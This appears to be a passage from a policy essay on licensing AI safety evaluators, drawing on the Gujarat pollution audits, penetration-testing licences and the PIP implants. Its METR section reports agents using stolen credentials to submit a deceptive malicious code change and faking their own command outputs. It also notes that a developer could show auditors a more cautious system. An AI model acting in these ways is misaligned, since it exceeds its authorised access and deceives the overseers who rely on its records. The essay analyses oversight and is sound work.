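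**Contract terms** also remain in force unless a statute overrides them. A court would probably not let a developer use its terms of service to block access that the law required it to provide. But a university team with an ordinary account has no such right of access, and a licence would not release it from its promise to follow the usage policy. The UK testing defence excuses crimes but does not mention contracts, so a developer could suspend an authorised charity for producing an illegal image even if the charity had committed no offence.

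Legislatures have already overridden contracts to protect research and criticism. UK copyright law lets people copy works they can lawfully read for computer analysis in non-commercial research, and any contract term that forbids this is unenforceable. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop customers from publishing honest reviews. An AI law could similarly void terms that ban good-faith safety testing. It would also need to restrict account suspensions, because a company that can't enforce a term in court can still close a tester's account. Longpre and colleagues' technical safe harbour addresses these suspensions.

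### Would unlicensed testers look unauthorised?

Independent researchers have reason to worry that if the government licenses some evaluators, courts or companies will treat all others as unauthorised. Lawyers sometimes argue that when a legislature expressly protects one group, it meant to exclude others. The US Register of Copyrights had a similar concern about the exemption she rejected in 2024.

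The argument should fail under the CFAA, because liability depends on whether the system's owner has let the person in, and a paying customer has the owner's permission with or without a government licence. The argument is more plausible under British law on illegal images. A prosecutor could argue that Parliament created a formal route for testers and that the charity ignored it. The charity could answer that the new image-generator offence keeps a separate defence for preventing crime and doesn't limit it to authorised testers. That is a good answer, but the charity would be giving it as a defendant in a criminal trial.

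The practical risk is greater than the legal one. A developer could rewrite its terms to allow adversarial testing only by licensed evaluators. This could weaken the position of unlicensed testers under the Computer Misuse Act, where permission depends on what the owner consented to. In a civil case, a developer could also present the lack of a licence as a sign of carelessness.

A savings clause, a provision stating that a new law leaves certain existing rights unchanged, could prevent much of this, but it would have to be specific. The American ban on circumventing access controls contains a savings clause for defences to copyright infringement, including fair use, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a federal appeals court held that the clause did not make fair use a defence to circumvention itself. A clause that merely preserved "existing rights" could similarly fail to protect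 AI researchers.

The following wording illustrates what a licensing act could include:

1. "A person needs a licence under this Act only to issue a report that this Act requires a licensed evaluator to issue. No licence is needed to test an AI model or to publish the results."
2. "The fact that a person has no licence is not evidence that the person lacked authorisation to use a computer, acted in bad faith or failed to take reasonable care."
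3. "This Act does not limit any defence, exemption or permission available to a person who has no licence."
4. "A licence does not authorise access to a computer without the consent of a person entitled to give it, except where this Act expressly requires that access."
5. "A contract term is unenforceable to the extent that it forbids testing of a publicly available model because the tester has no licence."

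The first three paragraphs address the researchers' main fear. The fourth stops licensed evaluators from claiming too much and protects companies like Hugging Face that have no part in the test. The fifth goes beyond a savings provision because it removes a term that a developer could otherwise enforce. Developers would resist it and could fairly ask for an exception where a test endangers other customers.

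Under this clause, the university team in the account test would be no worse off after licensing began. It would still have to follow the rest of the usage policy, and the developer could still suspend its account for asking about fraud. The charity would still need authorisation, or a broader defence in criminal law, before it could safely ask a model for an illegal image.

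## Whether licensing makes evaluators competent and independent

Licensing is worth its complications only if licensed evaluators do better or more honest work than the ones developers choose now. No AI evaluator holds such a licence yet, so the evidence has to come from other industries. The strongest evidence is an experiment on factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but the rules for auditors were strict on paper. The regulator certified each audit team and recertified it every two years. Team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed an inaccurate report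 could lose its certificate.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' readings and found that about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The gap was wider for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the particulate limit, but ordinary audits reported that only 7% did. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

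The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the rechecks earned more.

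Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants they audited was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28%.

Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest audits led plants to cut pollution when the plants risked a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

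The most important result for licensing is that audit firms working under both systems at once reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen or paid them. These firms held the same certificates under both systems, so incompetence can't explain most of the false reports, and stricter entry requirements would probably not have prevented them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They warn that the results might fade after two years if the engineers doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

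Gujarat's later reforms were less encouraging. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the state's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012. It introduced the first two in 2015, after the state's High Court agreed, but still had no on-site rechecks by 2019. Two other Indian states considered the model but made no changes. The experiment does not show that random assignment and fixed fees work without rechecks, and Duflo and colleagues had argued that a plant could still pay an unmonitored auditor on the side.

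### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest change to copy. Developers could pay into a fund run by a public body, which would pay evaluators for their time and computing. Evaluators would no longer need money or free credits directly from developers.

Random assignment is harder because there are few evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while the United States has roughly five frontier laboratories and few organisations that have tested their unreleased models. A biology specialist also can't replace a hacking specialist. But a regulator could vet two or three evaluators for each kind of risk and pick one at random. That would still stop a developer from dropping an evaluator because of an unfavourable report.

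Rechecks would work better for some parts of an evaluation than others. A developer can save an exact copy of a model, which, unlike a chimney's emissions, doesn't change from day to day. A second team can then repeat the first team's tests on that copy. The model's answers would vary somewhat, but enough repetitions would show whether the first team had skipped tests or misreported results.

But a second team can't determine whether those were the right tests. Gujarat's auditors compared a reading with a legal limit, whereas AI has few such limits. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. An accuracy bonus would also be risky because it could reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever did the recheck.

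The FRONTIER Act sets no penalty for rejecting an evaluator's recommendation. The Gujarat penalties suggest that even honest reports might change little under such a law.

### Licensed penetration testers

Since 2022, Singapore has licensed penetration testers, whom clients hire to try to break into their systems. Selling this service without a licence can lead to two years in prison, a fine of S$50,000 or both. Freelancers and foreign firms need a licence, but a company's own internal testers do not.

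To get a licence, a company had to show that its leaders were "fit and proper", which mainly meant that they had no record of fraud, dishonesty or bankruptcy. It also had to describe the relevant qualifications or experience of a leader or supervisor. The testers it employed did not need licences. According to its *FAQs* (2022), the regulator would not impose quality requirements "at the outset" because it wanted to balance security against the growth of the industry.

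The first major change came in February 2026, when the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026) gave licensees until the end of the year to obtain a certificate for their own cybersecurity. This is sensible, because a penetration tester knows where its clients are weak. But a firm could protect its clients' secrets and still be poor at finding flaws. Licensees must use "due care and skill", but no licence condition requires them to pass a test of skill. The note also gives no evidence on whether licensed firms have improved.

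Small firms and freelancers told the agency that certification would be a burden and asked for a simpler way to prove they were secure. The agency agreed to study the idea but insisted on the same minimum security for everyone.

The United Kingdom examines testers' skills more closely. Under its CHECK scheme, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves companies to test public-sector systems and critical infrastructure. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to have security clearance and a professional title in security testing, with a more senior title for team leaders. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* gives deadlines for obtaining these titles of March 2025 for leaders and March 2026 for other testers, who previously qualified through approved exams.

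CHECK also regulates how testers work. They must look for all obvious potential weaknesses within the agreed scope. If a client insists on an unsuitable test, the report must record the tester's advice and the client's decision. The report must also list any restrictions the client imposed, and the testing company's contract must allow it to give the NCSC a copy. An AI evaluator could adopt all of these rules now, without a licensing law.

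But the client still helps set the scope and can keep critical parts of its system out of the test. The NCSC can spot a badly explained flaw by reading the report, but not one the testers missed. To measure how much approved testers miss, a second team would have to test some of the same systems, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

Conflicts of interest are also weaker in penetration testing than in AI evaluation. A hospital that pays for a test usually wants to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. An AI developer wants that too, but it may also need a favourable report to satisfy a regulator or release a product. The Singaporean and British schemes are therefore better models for checking competence and security than for ensuring independence.

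### The PIP breast implants

Approved certifiers can also fail by examining the wrong thing. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in Europe with the approval of TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV's job was to assess PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing and making the implants. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone.

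According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records, which might have revealed the silicone purchases, and never ordered tests of the implants. The court held that EU law did not generally require a certifier to make unannounced visits, examine business records or test products unless it had evidence that a product might not meet the rules.

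TÜV could therefore have done what the law generally required and still missed the fraud. The EU has since made certifiers visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. AI compliance audits could fail in the same way if a licensed auditor approved a developer's testing procedure without testing the model. A company that knew the audit dates could also prepare a more cautious version of its system for the auditor.

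### What METR's investigation cost

METR's investigators who examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face incident were competent and took no fee, but they depended on OpenAI for almost everything they used.

The investigators needed about $400,000 in free credits over six days, and they also needed OpenAI to raise the limit on how fast they could use its model. The limit rose from 40 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute to 400 million by the last visit, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). If OpenAI had left the limit unchanged, the investigators might not have had time to analyse the documents, even with access to every one they wanted.

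They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious mistakes. It missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and it invented differences between two sets of records. Its analysis also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents it was examining. For example, when one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

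About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

The investigators had little choice but to use an AI model, since people could not have read so much in six days. They could have used another company's model, but OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor's system process its secrets. Running a model on METR's own computers would have avoided that problem, but METR would have needed a lot of equipment.

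OpenAI also influenced what the investigation covered. It set the dates, added one of the seven questions and limited the public report to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 records that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it supplied a fuller set of nearly 1,200, selected more broadly.

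A licence with a strong right of access could have given METR the fuller set of records from the start, but it would not by itself have paid for the computing. California's SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the result, but it might allow OpenAI's credits, since nobody has suggested that OpenAI offered them in return for a favourable report. The evaluator is instead under pressure because it hopes to be invited back.

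Evaluators also need reliable records as well as access to them. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. In the OpenAI case, agents had faked the output of some of their own commands in about 7% of the records, a problem accountants rarely face. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a developer would need to store its logs where its agents could not alter them.

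### How many evaluators a six-monthly duty would need

A rough estimate of the work involved in the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments can start from the Institute for Security and Technology's count of five frontier laboratories, which gives ten assessments a year. The estimate also assumes that a full-time evaluator works 240 days a year.

| Work on each assessment | Basis for the assumption | Full-time evaluators needed |
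|---|---|---|
| Three people for 20 working days | The size of METR's team at OpenAI, and the time AEF-1 says testers often need | 2.5 |
| Six people for four months | Apollo's agreement with OpenAI | 20 |
| Three teams of six for four months | Separate teams for biology, hacking and loss of control | 60 |

The first figure is almost certainly too low for an assessment that must cover a company's safeguards, governance and monitoring. The second and third are more realistic, but they leave out managers, security staff and the follow-up opinions the bill requires.

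Sixty people is a lot for a field this small. METR has produced 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, about four a year, and most cover a narrower set of risks than the bill does. The same specialists will also be in demand for the EU code's evaluations and, from 2028, for audits in Illinois.

Computing would cost about $4 million a year if each assessment used as much as METR's investigation, or about $53 million if evaluators kept up METR's daily rate for four months. Twenty evaluators at an assumed $500,000 each, including overheads, would add $10 million. The bill counts a developer as very large only if it has spent at least $10 billion over three years, so even the higher total of $63 million is less than 0.5% of what five such developers would spend on AI in a year. The industry can afford this much evaluation, but it can't quickly produce enough experienced evaluators.

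### Professional standards and unsettled methods

Supporters of licensing hope to build a profession the public can trust, with common rules and a way to remove people who break them. Evaluators would also risk losing their licences if they did poor or dishonest work. Duflo and colleagues think a similar risk may have helped in Gujarat, where well-paid auditors had more reason to fear losing their certificates. But the ordinary auditors could lose their certificates too, and many still filed false reports because hardly anyone checked them.

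Supporters' best reply is that Gujarat had licensing without supervision. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation. They similarly concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI developers accountable and that much depended on how institutions selected, protected and supervised auditors. Their proposals included an audit oversight board. On this view, a licensing office could do a lot of good if it regularly repeated evaluators' work, but little if it only examined applications.

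Others think licensing is premature. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* (2024) that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, without the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and its top priority was to develop the science of evaluations. Access has improved a great deal since then, but the methods are still changing quickly. A regulator that licensed evaluators for their skill with today's tests could reward them for continuing to use those tests after models had outgrown them.

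This is a good argument against licensing particular methods, but a weaker one against regulating conduct. A regulator can require evaluators to disclose who pays them, protect secrets, keep their data and report what a developer withheld, even before the science is settled. CHECK already requires penetration testers to do several of these things.

Reports could also state more clearly how thorough the work was. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for mandatory audits and so has an interest in showing that they are feasible. Still, the levels would help with the prematurity problem, because an evaluator could issue a modest report now without implying it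 had ruled out every danger.

### Exclusion and capture

Academics, journalists and small groups have the most to lose from licensing. They often find problems that a company did not think to ask about, as Reid Southen did when he showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images. He would have had little reason to buy a licence before starting. Singapore's consultation suggests that even professional testers can struggle to afford certification.

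Licensing's defenders can answer that most of the American proposals leave unlicensed testing legal, although developers might still reserve deeper access for licence holders.

Tiered status would help if the tiers depended on how much harm a tester could do with its access. A team with an ordinary chatbot account would need no status. A group that wanted early access through the developer's servers could register and show that it had basic security. Only an evaluator that handled model weights or wrote the legally required report would need a full licence. Singapore's insistence on equal security for large and small firms makes sense at that highest tier, because a stolen model is just as dangerous whoever loses it. Fees could rise with the tier, and a licensed evaluator could hire a small group for a single specialist test.

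Anthropic assigns its own evaluators to tiers based partly on its experience with each one. A public scheme would need published criteria and a right of appeal, or it would favour established groups in the same way.

The risk of capture is that evaluators come to serve the developers they assess, and that the licensing office comes to serve the evaluators it licenses. Established evaluators could support strict entry rules that keep out competitors. Fathom had a similar interest when it sponsored California's SB 813, because it expected to be one of the few organisations that could qualify.

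Developers already choose nearly all of their private evaluators and often supply the computing those evaluators use. Critics sometimes overlook this when they compare a captured licensing system with an ideal independent one. Pooled funding and random assignment would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers. The fund would have to cover computing as well as fees, and no developer should be able to withhold its contribution because of a bad report.

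These remedies work less well against capture of the licensing office itself. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees but left out the rechecks that would have exposed bad auditors. Officials gave 3ie no reason, and 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have played a part. An AI licensing law could guard against this by setting a minimum share of evaluations that a second team must repeat, setting aside money for the work, and requiring the office to publish how often the two teams disagreed.
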